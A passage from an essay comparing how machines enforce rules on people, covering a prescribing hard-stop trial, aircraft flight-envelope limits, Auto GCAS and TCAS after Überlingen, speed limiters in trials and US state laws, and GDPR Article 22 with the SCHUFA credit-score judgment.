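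The block had a very large effect, but requiring a response had no detectable effect. The trials involved different drugs and control groups, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result fits the earlier evidence that doctors dismiss alerts by habit. Doctors come to click again or type a reason as part of that habit, and they are less able to make a phone call without thinking.

The researchers stopped the blocking trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom attributed the delays to clinicians who got distracted partway through prescribing and never called the pharmacist.

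This explanation also casts some doubt on the 57.2 per cent figure. The trial counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. A doctor who meant to phone the pharmacist, got called to another bed and forgot would count as a success. The trial probably counted the four delayed patients as successes for the same reason.

Both groups could end up talking to a pharmacist, but if nobody called, a patient in the control group got both drugs and a patient in the blocked group went without one. The block therefore protected patients whose doctors hadn't considered the interaction, but it put patients at risk when their doctors had considered it and were then too busy to call.

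At the control group's rate, the 194 blocked alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the block produced about 85 more. Comparing these 85 with the four delays doesn't show whether the block did more good than harm, because the figures don't show how many of the 85 would have led to bleeding. In an editorial reported by International Business Times, David Bates, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was most worried about the delayed antibiotic, which is the best drug for certain serious infections. He thought patients with these infections faced a greater risk from going without it than from the drug combination.

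Accounts differ on whether the delays hurt anyone. Penn Medicine, the university health system where the trial took place, says none of the four patients was harmed. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the block "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*

The hospital's ethics board first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that denying it to the control group would be unethical. The board then allowed the trial on condition that somebody monitored patients for harm, and the monitoring revealed the delays in the blocked group. If the hospital had introduced the block without a trial, it would have seen dangerous prescriptions fall and might never have looked for patients who went without treatment.

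Wider research on hard stops has shown fairly well that they change what clinicians order, but it too has not shown that patients come to less harm under a hard stop than under a soft stop, which only warns. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles and found four studies that compared the two. Hard stops did better in three, and in the fourth there was no difference in how doctors renewed orders for physical restraints. TechTarget reports that none of the studies compared rates of adverse events.

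### Limits on a pilot's controls

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In airliners where the pilot's control movements pass through a computer, the computer can keep the aircraft inside this range. The two largest manufacturers have done this differently.

On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, the computers stop the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome it with more force. The Airbus limits correspond to the preventing setting in a car, and the Boeing limit to the resisting setting.

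A good argument for the fixed limit is that a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the wing is to stalling (losing lift). The computer finds the steepest climb the wing can sustain. The pilot loses some options but can use the rest faster and more reliably when there may be no time to find the limit by feel.

But an airliner can survive loads above the limit that the computers enforce. It must withstand 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g without breaking. A pilot about to hit a mountain would accept a bent wing to avoid it, but a fixed limit of 2.5 g doesn't allow that choice. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747, which had no computers enforcing such limits, pulled out of a dive over the Pacific at about 5 g and landed with part of the tail missing. A fixed load limit might have prevented that recovery, though a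 fixed limit on bank angle might also have prevented the dive.

Enforcement can also end during a flight, and pilots need to know when it does. If an Airbus loses reliable speed readings, its computers stop enforcing some limits, and a pilot who is used to pulling the stick all the way back can then stall the aircraft. *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, a position of the pilots' association ALPA Japan, calls for aircraft to show such changes clearly and for crews to be able to undo or override an automatic change at once when it is wrong or when safety requires it. Being able to undo or override the change wouldn't help with missing speed readings, because pilots can't restore data that the aircraft no longer has.

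### A jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes full control of an aircraft. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Less than four seconds before the jet would have hit the ground, the system rolled it upright, put it into a 5 g climb and levelled it off.

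The system predicts the jet's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes the controls, flies the recovery and hands them back. Designers gave it three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm, for example by pulling harder than the pilot or the aircraft can stand.
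2. Do not interfere with low flying, combat manoeuvres or close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last in the ranking, which means that designers would rather leave the pilot to avoid some crashes than have a system that pulls aircraft up when nothing is wrong. Engineers call these interruptions nuisance activations, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes avoiding them its main design aim.

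A system can avoid nuisance activations by acting late. Suppose a jet dives at 200 metres per second and needs 500 metres of height to pull out. A system with a margin of 50 metres takes over at 550 metres, when almost no pilot would still be planning to dive. One with a margin of 1,000 metres takes over at 1,500 metres, less than five seconds earlier, and would interrupt every pilot who meant to pull out at 900. The system with the smaller margin takes away hardly any choice that a conscious pilot would want, but it leaves less room for an error in the map.

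The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths, but it helped to develop the system.

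An unconscious pilot can't make choices, so the machine takes none away by taking control. It keeps him alive and then returns the controls, so he can go on making choices that he would otherwise have lost for good. The case for enforcement is weaker when the person is awake and might have information that the machine lacks.

### Commands that pilots carry out by hand

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, works out their height and how fast they are closing, and estimates the time until they are nearest to each other. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet the system announces traffic 48 seconds before that point, and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, it commands a climb or a descent. If both aircraft have the equipment, the two units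 coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, without asking the air traffic controller.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the phones and the visual conflict warning. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

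Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the command to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, unaware of the commands, repeated his instruction. The copilot mentioned the climb command again five seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

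German investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had learned, so calling this disobedience would be unfair to the Tupolev's crew. Their manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but elsewhere stressed following its commands even when they contradicted the controller. The Boeing's operator had a clear rule that TCAS commands came first.

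The refusal was dangerous because the other crew was relying on compliance. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators as saying that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if the Boeing had ignored its command and stayed level, since the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. Either source of instructions could have worked if both crews had given it priority. A pilot who ignores TCAS can collide with one who obeys it, whereas a driver who ignores a navigation system usually bears the result alone.

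A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had followed the same pattern. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending when TCAS commanded a climb, while a DC-10 was descending as its own TCAS had commanded. The crews could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10, seriously injuring nine people on board. The 747's crew avoided a collision by sight after the controller and TCAS had failed to prevent the conflict, which is an argument for leaving pilots at the controls, but the Überlingen collision happened at night, when it is harder to judge another aircraft's path by sight.

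In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, gave the machine's command priority over the air traffic controller's, MiGFlug reports. The rule still leaves pilots some judgement. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says the machine's commands outrank everything except fundamentals such as avoiding terrain, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

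But the pilots still move the controls, so they can fail to follow the rule. In June 2011, an experienced crew near Fribourg in Switzerland began a commanded climb, then reversed it when a controller told them to descend. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* records that their aircraft passed an Airbus 50 feet away vertically and about 1.1 kilometres away horizontally. Investigators could not explain the crew's action.

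After Überlingen, German investigators also recommended sending the system's commands to controllers automatically, which would have alerted the Zurich controller that he was contradicting them. They recommended auditing how crews responded to the commands, too. This non-compliance reporting encourages crews to follow the rule but leaves them in control of the aircraft. For fighter aircraft, the developers of Auto GCAS have built a companion system that flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself.

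### Who makes the judgement

Enforcement stops people from refusing an order when they are right to refuse as well as when they are wrong. The harm this does depends on how often they are right, and a made-up example shows how sensitive the balance can be. Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders for a risky pair of drugs. In 950 cases the order is a mistake that causes 1 unit of harm if it goes through, and in the other 50 the patient needs both drugs and suffers 10 units of harm without them.

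| Design | Mistakes that go through | Needed orders that fail | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that stops a tenth of mistakes | 855 | 0 | 855 |
| Complete block | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Block with a phone route; few give up | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| Block with a phone route; half give up | 50 | 25 | 300 |

The complete block causes less harm than the alert here. But if 100 of the 1,000 orders were needed, the block would cause 1,000 units of harm and the alert 810. Whoever installs the block has to know roughly how often doctors have good reasons, which a log of overridden alerts can't show unless somebody has checked the patients. The phone route causes the least harm in both of its rows, but its advantage shrinks quickly as doctors with good reasons give up.

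Under a complete block, whoever writes the rule decides in advance, for every patient, whether the two drugs are safe together. Strom's team foresaw one legitimate use of the combination, preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, and built an exception for it into the software. A doctor with a different reason for prescribing both drugs had to persuade a pharmacist.

People who write rules can study thousands of cases without interruptions or a patient waiting. The engineers who programmed TCAS could compare manoeuvres for years, while the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the command and the collision. Enforcement looks best when the rule needs few facts and the machine has them, as when an F-16 is heading into a hillside. Prescribing is a harder case because patients need drugs for more varied reasons, many of which are never recorded.

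A badly written block can also endanger more patients than one doctor with poor judgement, because it applies to every doctor in the hospital, including those who would have seen the problem. The rule may also change when it is programmed into the machine. When North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, hospital administrators implemented the limits through alerts and default prescription lengths, typically three, five or seven days. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, one administrator described alerts that meant doctors "cannot prescribe for more than that". Before a doctor can ask anyone to change such a limit, she has to know whether the legislature, the hospital or the software supplier set it.

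Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard alerts very sparingly, where there is no acceptable alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. That seems a sensible test, since a doctor would extremely rarely be right to refuse such an alert, and a wrong refusal would do severe harm.

### Emergency overrides

The usual remedy for the loss of good refusals is an emergency override. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions one for pilots, and a US rule for autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, requires that the autopilot create no hazard when the crew applies force to override it. A pilot can push the controls without first finding a button. This kind of override gives people back a real choice, provided they know about it, have time to use it and recognise that the machine is wrong.

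The override also allows bad refusals. A pilot who can't tell which way is up may feel that the aircraft is flying level while it dives. If Auto GCAS starts to roll the jet, the movement will feel like a malfunction, and he may override the only thing that could save him. Designers can't block his override without also blocking a pilot who correctly sees that the map is wrong, because the machine receives the same input from both.

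Designers could instead make the override hard enough to use that only people with strong reasons will bother. The phone call in the Philadelphia trial worked this way, and Penn Medicine describes the method as deliberately inconvenient. But a three-minute call is much harder to make when two other patients are getting worse than on a quiet afternoon, so an override meant for emergencies becomes hardest to use during one.

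People also find workarounds that nobody designed. Powers and colleagues describe a study in which a hard stop required staff to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Recording didn't increase, and staff reported avoiding the template. In another study, researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Entering false values preserves the person's choice, but it corrupts the information that other staff and the machine rely on. The named exception for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia carried the same risk, since a doctor in a hurry could have typed it even if it wasn't true.

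Letting people override the machine first and explain afterwards avoids the delay. Hospitals use this approach, called "breaking the glass", for locked patient records. The clinician opens the record at once, and the software logs the access for review. A similar override for prescriptions would have let the four patients in Philadelphia get their drugs immediately. The order would then no longer be enforced, but refusals would be reported, and doctors who feared the review might comply to protect themselves.

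## One device at four settings: speed assistance in cars

Doctors, pilots and couriers do such different work that it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their behaviour is due to their machines. Speed assistance makes the comparison easier because the driver's task stays the same whether the device warns against speeding, resists it, reports it or prevents it.

### Six months with an overridable limiter

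*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes four successive British trials with a fleet of 20 cars. Two took place around Leeds and two in a more rural part of Leicestershire. In each area, one trial recruited private motorists and the other recruited employees of local organisations. Each participant drove one of the cars for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 km, including 352,109 km with the limiter on.

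The limiter held the car at about the speed limit, but drivers could override it without penalty by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator right down.

While the limiter was on, drivers covered significantly less distance above the limit on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. There had already been little speeding on 60 mph roads, mostly because of their layout. The limiter mainly removed the fastest driving and hardly changed speeds below the limit. Speeding returned when the researchers switched it off. Across the four trials, drivers sped as much in the last month as in the first, although some individual trials showed a lasting effect.

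Drivers' questionnaire answers were more encouraging than their driving. At the end of the trial, they had weaker intentions to speed than before it, and they were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, though more likely to believe that it would make them feel good. They also reported fewer errors and violations, even after the limiter was switched off, when the cars' records showed that speeding had returned. Both the reports and the records could be accurate, because the questionnaire covered more than speeding, but the records are better evidence of speed.

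The drivers' sense of control over speeding did not change. They felt more in control of disengaging the limiter than before the trial, probably because they had found out how easy it was. Their sense of control was accurate, since they could speed whenever they wanted. The result doesn't show how people would feel about a limiter they couldn't override.

### Who overrides

Drivers overrode the limiter most on 70 mph roads. Younger drivers overrode it more than older ones, and men more than women. People who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than those who hadn't, but only on fast roads and not on 30 mph ones. In towns, private motorists overrode it more than employees did, but on 70 mph roads employees overrode it more.

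Lai and colleagues conclude that the people who most need the device tend to use it least, which is a weakness of an easy override. But they judge need by how much people speed, not why. Participants felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or driving in fast traffic, so some overrides were probably sensible. The override totals don't separate a driver who overrode for five seconds to pass a lorry from one who did so out of impatience.

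The Leeds researchers also estimated how much different versions of speed assistance could reduce injury accidents:

| Version | Estimated reduction in injury accidents |
|---|---|
| Advice | 2.7% |
| Limiter that drivers can override | 12.0% |
| Limiter that drivers cannot override | 28.9% |

These figures are a model's estimates, not observed changes in accidents. The British cars had only the overridable limiter, so the other two estimates depend on assumptions about equipment these drivers never used. Removing the override adds 16.9 points, more than half of the largest estimate. A gain that large is still plausible if the drivers who override the limiter are also the ones who take the most risk.

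It is easy to apply the largest estimate of crash reduction to the wrong kind of speed assistance. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) cites later work by the Leeds team for the claim that wide adoption of speed assistance could cut crashes by about 30 per cent. That is close to the estimate for a limiter that nobody can override and about eleven times the estimate for advice. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but the system only has to warn the driver.

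### Warnings and money

In the Danish trial, some of the 153 drivers got the voice warnings, some got the penalty points against their 30 per cent insurance discount, some got both and some got neither. Lahrmann and colleagues found that warnings and penalty points each reduced the share of distance driven above the speed at which the equipment responded, and that warnings reduced it more. They found no statistically significant interaction between the two, so there was no clear sign that penalties worked better or worse alongside warnings. Speeding returned to its earlier level when the researchers turned the equipment off, as it had in Britain.

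*Controlled study of ISA effects* (Harms, Klarborg and colleagues, 2007), an early report on the same project, shows how large the differences could be. The study followed 31 drivers aged 18 to 28 for six weeks without treatment and then for two six-week periods with it. The table shows the share of distance they drove at more than 5 km/h over the limit, calculated from the reported distances.

| Group | Drivers | Before | First six weeks | Second six weeks |
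|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 20.1% | 26.3% | 23.9% |
| Penalty points only | 7 | 18.5% | 14.2% | 7.6% |
| Warnings only | 7 | 17.2% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Warnings and penalty points | 9 | 19.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Drivers who risked money but heard no warnings sped much more than drivers who heard warnings and risked nothing, so a more coercive design doesn't always change behaviour more. One likely reason is that a lot of speeding comes from inattention. A penalty can't deter a driver who hasn't noticed she is speeding, but a spoken warning lets her notice and slow down for her own reasons.

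The comparison tested more than coercion, though. The penalty group had to rely on road signs, and could see what their speeding had cost them only after an overnight update to their accounts. Their speeding fell by almost half from the first six weeks to the second, perhaps because they were learning what it cost, so the penalty might have looked more effective in a longer comparison. The most they could lose was also an insurance discount, so the result is weak evidence of how drivers would respond to penalties as severe as losing a licence.

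The early figures are also shaky. The statistical tests seem to treat about 3,450 measurements from 31 people as independent, which overstates the certainty. Harms and colleagues could not show that adding penalties to warnings helped. Their drivers were unusually willing. The project wrote to 11,400 young car owners, and by September 2006 only 50 had signed a contract. Young owners who hadn't volunteered held similar attitudes to speeding but thought much less of the equipment.

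The Danish result also doesn't apply directly to the European alert. Both systems only advise the driver, but the Danish voice was much harder to ignore because it kept going until the driver slowed down, whereas the European alert soon falls silent.

### What drivers say they would accept

In a survey by Reagan and Cicchino, 1,802 American drivers each read about one version of speed assistance: a warning, a pedal that pushes back, or a limiter. The survey described the pedal and the limiter as easy to override. More than 60 per cent found the warning acceptable or would keep it on, compared with about half for the other two. Adjusting for drivers' other characteristics removed much of this difference, although people were still 21 per cent more likely to say they would keep the pedal on than the limiter.

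Drivers seemed to care more about how far over the limit they could go before the equipment responded than about what it did. Only a quarter to a third of each group would accept a response at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, while majorities would accept one at 10 mph over. Many drivers apparently object less to being held back by a machine than to being held back for slight speeding. The designers of the fighter jet's ground-collision system made a similar judgement when they ranked avoiding needless interruptions above preventing crashes.

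After living with a limiter in the British trials, 54 per cent of participants were willing to have one in their own car, 62 per cent approved of requiring it in all new cars, and 56 per cent approved of making every driver use it. Their satisfaction with the limiter had dipped at first and then risen over the months.

### A city that limits its own drivers

New York City fitted active limiters to 500 of its own vehicles, including trucks and school buses. The time they spent more than 11 mph over the limit was 64 per cent lower than in a control group, according to ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024). On highways and other fast roads the reduction was 82 per cent. Speeding also fell in the 158 vehicles with a history of speeding tickets or other signs of risky driving. A London trial with 360 vehicles found a 62 per cent reduction.

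A limiter that always worked and that drivers could not override would have prevented nearly all of this speeding. Some speeding remained, but the published summary doesn't show how much came from overrides and how much from faults such as wrong speed limits.

The city then announced an expansion to 2,100 vehicles. It is now making speed limiters standard on all its non-emergency vehicles, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget* (2026). City employees didn't choose the limiters, but the limiters affect only the vehicles they drive for work, not their own cars.

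### Limiters by law

American states have begun to require speed limiters on people's own cars, usually after serious or repeated speeding. These requirements are at the strict end of the range, while the European rules began at the lenient end but apply to everyone who buys a new car.

Virginia's programme began on 1 July 2026. Judges may order a speed limiter for reckless driving, which includes driving 20 mph over the limit or faster than 85 mph on any road (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). If a driver exceeded 100 mph, the judge must order one unless the court suspends the licence. At a demonstration described in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, a driver pushed the accelerator to the floor and an alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 on another.

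Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2026, but the state has until October 2027 to set up the programme it requires, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Motor Vehicles* (2026). The motor vehicle agency will run the programme, which will be mandatory for drivers with enough penalty points for speeding, reckless driving or racing to lose their licence. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) estimated that about 678 drivers a year would qualify under the first version of the bill.

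The table adds three more programmes. The details for Arizona and the starting dates come from *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line.

| Place and start | Who gets a limiter | Room to exceed the limit | If the driver refuses the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2026 | Drivers convicted of reckless driving or racing, or with too many points | A few seconds for overtaking, by one account | Licence stays suspended |
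| Maryland, by October 2027 | Drivers whose points for speeding or similar offences would cost them their licence | The law mentions none | Suspension until they complete the programme |
| New York City, 2027 | Owners of vehicles with at least 16 speed-camera tickets in 12 months | Not stated | Rising fines, then loss of the vehicle's registration |
| Arizona, July 2027 | Some drivers convicted of serious speeding | 10 mph over for 60 seconds | Loss of the licence |
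| Washington State, January 2029 | Drivers punished for reckless driving or excessive speeding | Three overrides a month | No restricted licence, or a further offence |

The "few seconds" in Virginia is an AAA spokesman's figure, quoted in WTVR's *Virginia law allows judges to install speed-limiting tech in cars of drivers* (2026). The New York rule applies to the vehicle, so a mother whose son gets 16 tickets in her car will have to fit a limiter to it.

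These devices all prevent speeding, but they report very different amounts of information about the driver. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires a log that can reach the programme's administrators within 24 hours of collection, and a record of every attempt to bypass the device. Maryland's installers must report to the agency at least every 30 days, but the agency and its contractors must destroy the data within 30 days of collecting them. In Washington, the companies that run the devices may share data only under a court order, except for records of installation and removal. The states want the data as proof that drivers who are being punished aren't cheating.

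### Three overrides a month

Washington's planned limiter falls between a complete block and an ordinary soft stop. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025) requires an override that lets the vehicle exceed the limit up to three times each calendar month. The driver doesn't have to type a reason or persuade anyone, which avoids the problem with the phone call in the Philadelphia prescribing trial.

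But a limit on the number of overrides applies whatever the driver's reasons. A driver who has used all three to pass tractors has none left if her passenger stops breathing late in the month.

A careful driver would therefore try to save an override for an emergency. Suppose she has one left at the start of a 30-day month, with a 1 in 50 chance that an emergency will come up before the month ends. If she values being able to speed in an emergency at 500, keeping the override is worth 500 / 50 = 10, and she should use it on an ordinary errand only if she gains more than 10. By the last day, the chance of an emergency has fallen to about 1 in 1,500, so the override is worth only about 0.33. It expires at midnight, so she might as well use it to get home two minutes earlier. A monthly ration thus discourages casual speeding early in the month but encourages it at the end. Letting drivers carry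 over an unused override would reduce that temptation.

Rationing preserves more choice than the small number suggests. Take the earlier example of a limiter that leaves four of a car's eight speed bands, and suppose the driver makes 60 journeys a month. Without a limiter she has 180 bits of empowerment over the month, and with one she has 120. If each override frees her for one journey, then up to three overrides multiply the possible sequences of journeys by

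1 + 60 + 1,770 + 34,220 = 36,051,

where the terms count the ways to pick no journeys, one, two or three. That adds about 15 bits. She can speed on only 5 per cent of her journeys but gets back a quarter of the 60 bits she lost, because she decides which journeys they are. The figure says nothing about whether an override will be left when she needs it.

Read literally, the law also ties the overrides to the car rather than the driver, because it restricts how often "the vehicle" may exceed the speed limit. On that reading, a husband who shares the car could use up his wife's overrides, and a driver with two cars would have six.

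Overriding the device doesn't make speeding legal, either. Drivers remain "exclusively responsible" for driving lawfully, and the act makes the override subject to an existing state law that lets drivers briefly exceed the limit to pass a slower vehicle. The driver with the sick passenger could press the button, but the police and the courts would judge her reasons afterwards, and she could still get a ticket.

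Arizona restricts how far and for how long drivers can exceed the speed limit, rather than how often. Its limiter must let them go 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds, which is often long enough to finish overtaking but helps little on a 20-mile drive to hospital. Washington's override suits rare, urgent needs better, provided the driver has one left. The effect of Arizona's rule will depend heavily on how soon drivers can use another 60 seconds. If they can do so immediately, they could stay 10 mph over the limit almost all the time.

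### A limiter or no licence

In Virginia, some drivers will choose whether to have a limiter. A driver who collects 18 penalty points within 12 months receives a 90-day suspension and has 30 days to choose between accepting it and driving with a limiter for nine months, according to Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*. After a reckless-driving conviction, the judge makes that choice.

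A software developer who works from home might well prefer 90 days without driving to the limiter. A nurse who visits patients in the countryside would lose her job, so she has far more to lose by refusing the limiter, although the state offers both the same terms. Participants also pay for the programme unless a court or the administrators find that they can't afford it.

Supporters argue that the limiter gives people more freedom than they would otherwise have. Land Line's *States push speed limiters to crack down on super speeders* quotes Quang Nguyen, the legislator behind Arizona's law, as saying it was about "Big Brother already removing the privilege to drive". He wanted people to be able to go to work. The argument is sound for anyone who would certainly have lost their licence, because the offer of a limiter only adds to their options.

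Offering drivers speed assistance as an alternative to suspension doesn't preserve their choice if the state also makes suspension worse. In Maryland, a first suspension for penalty points normally lasts between 2 and 30 days. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 107*, a driver who is required to join the speed assistance programme and doesn't will stay suspended until he completes it. Someone who would have preferred to go without a car for a month no longer has that option. Legislators at one stage amended the bill to make participation voluntary, but they made it compulsory again before the bill passed.

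The argument also fails for drivers who would not have lost their licence. If judges order limiters for people they would previously only have fined, those people lose options. Virginia's law can also affect drivers before conviction, because anyone awaiting trial may install a limiter and the court may take that into account. Manoli Loupassi, a defence lawyer, told Boleman that he would encourage many of his clients to install one. That is sensible advice, but a driver who thinks she is innocent may also feel pressure to follow it.

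Drivers can also ignore a suspension and keep driving illegally. Washington's legislators cite an estimate that more than 70 per cent of people with suspended licences do so. No machine enforces the suspension, so their cars still start. For many people, the real alternative to driving with a limiter may therefore be driving illegally without one. This is probably the best argument for the limiter, because it could make the roads safer while leaving drivers more legal choice than a suspension would.

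But a limiter enforces the speed limit only in the car that has one, so Virginia also orders participants to fit limiters to every car they own, bars them from driving any other, and makes tampering a crime. A participant could still break the rule by borrowing someone else's car. In New York, an owner might not install the limiter at all. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who proposed the programme, said after it passed that it still needed clear measures to make sure drivers install the device. The state's last resort is to suspend the car's registration, which doesn't physically prevent anyone from driving it.

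A driver who chooses the limiter gives up thousands of later decisions about whether to speed. If he knows he speeds when he is late and wants to stop, the limiter helps him act on his own reasons. If he chooses it only to keep his job, he has taken the lesser of two penalties. He would fill in the same form in either case, so the form doesn't show why he chose it.

Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge who supports limiters, asked WTOP what happens on the day a driver's suspension ends. The same question applies when the limiter comes out. In both the British and the Danish trials, speeding returned among the volunteer drivers once the equipment was off. Convicted drivers may respond differently after nine months and a court case, but Virginia's programme is too new to show whether they do. By mid-July 2026, Boleman had been unable to confirm that a judge had enrolled anyone.

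## Where the law draws the line

A judge hearing a complaint about a computerised decision often has to settle whether a person or a machine made it. Legal duties depend on the answer, which must be one or the other, even though how much people contribute to such decisions varies widely.

These disputes usually involve one person who acts on a machine's output and another who is affected by the result. For example, a warehouse manager signs a dismissal letter that software drafted, and a picker loses her job. The law mainly aims to protect the picker, but whether it protects her often depends on how much choice the manager exercised.

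### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then it must provide safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the person's right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

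These duties depend on the word "solely". If the manager's signature turns a dismissal into a human decision, the employer can avoid them by having somebody sign.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system "quasi-automated" if it includes people only to rubber-stamp the machine's output. His examples include police who search air passengers flagged by software. The officers can in theory ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because the police use each search to test and adjust the software, so a skipped search leaves a gap in the data. He bases this partly on conversations with people who know the system, which is thin evidence. The time pressure at borders is better documented. The EU's border agency has said that guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller.

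EU data-protection authorities addressed the loophole in their 2017 guidelines, which required oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Wagner expands this into seven criteria: the operator's time, qualifications, legal liability, support, access to information, need to adapt to the system, and authority to change the result, which the operator should also use regularly.

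Two of these criteria could mislead a court. Wagner treats heavy liability as a sign that the operator is there to take the blame, but surgeons carry heavy liability and still make their own decisions. He also suspects quasi-automation when the operator very rarely disagrees with the machine. But someone who carefully checks a very accurate system, like the one in the lung pathology trial, will also rarely overrule it.

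### A credit score becomes a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and delete the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

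The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

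Everyone agreed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. To assess the score's effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role" in whether the applicant got credit, the CJEU held that calculating it was itself a decision.

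The CJEU also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation. She would have a right to one from the bank, but the bank generally couldn't explain the score because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Under the judgment, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court still had to check whether German law authorises such scoring, and it already had serious doubts because the German rule covers the use of a score but not its creation.

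### From the signature to the outcome

Before the judgment, SCHUFA could argue that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan. Now a bank clerk's signature isn't enough to show that the bank made the decision if the score determined the outcome in practice.

A credit score may be only advice to the clerk who sees it, but if clerks hardly ever depart from it, the score can be a decision in law, even if the software and the rules stay the same. Under the oracle-machine model of Chiodo and colleagues, the score would still be advice, because the model leaves out how often clerks depart from it.

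According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. SCHUFA's legal duties would therefore depend on how each bank's staff use the score. The same score would be a decision by SCHUFA at a bank where clerks follow it, but not at one where they weigh it against the applicant's bank statements.

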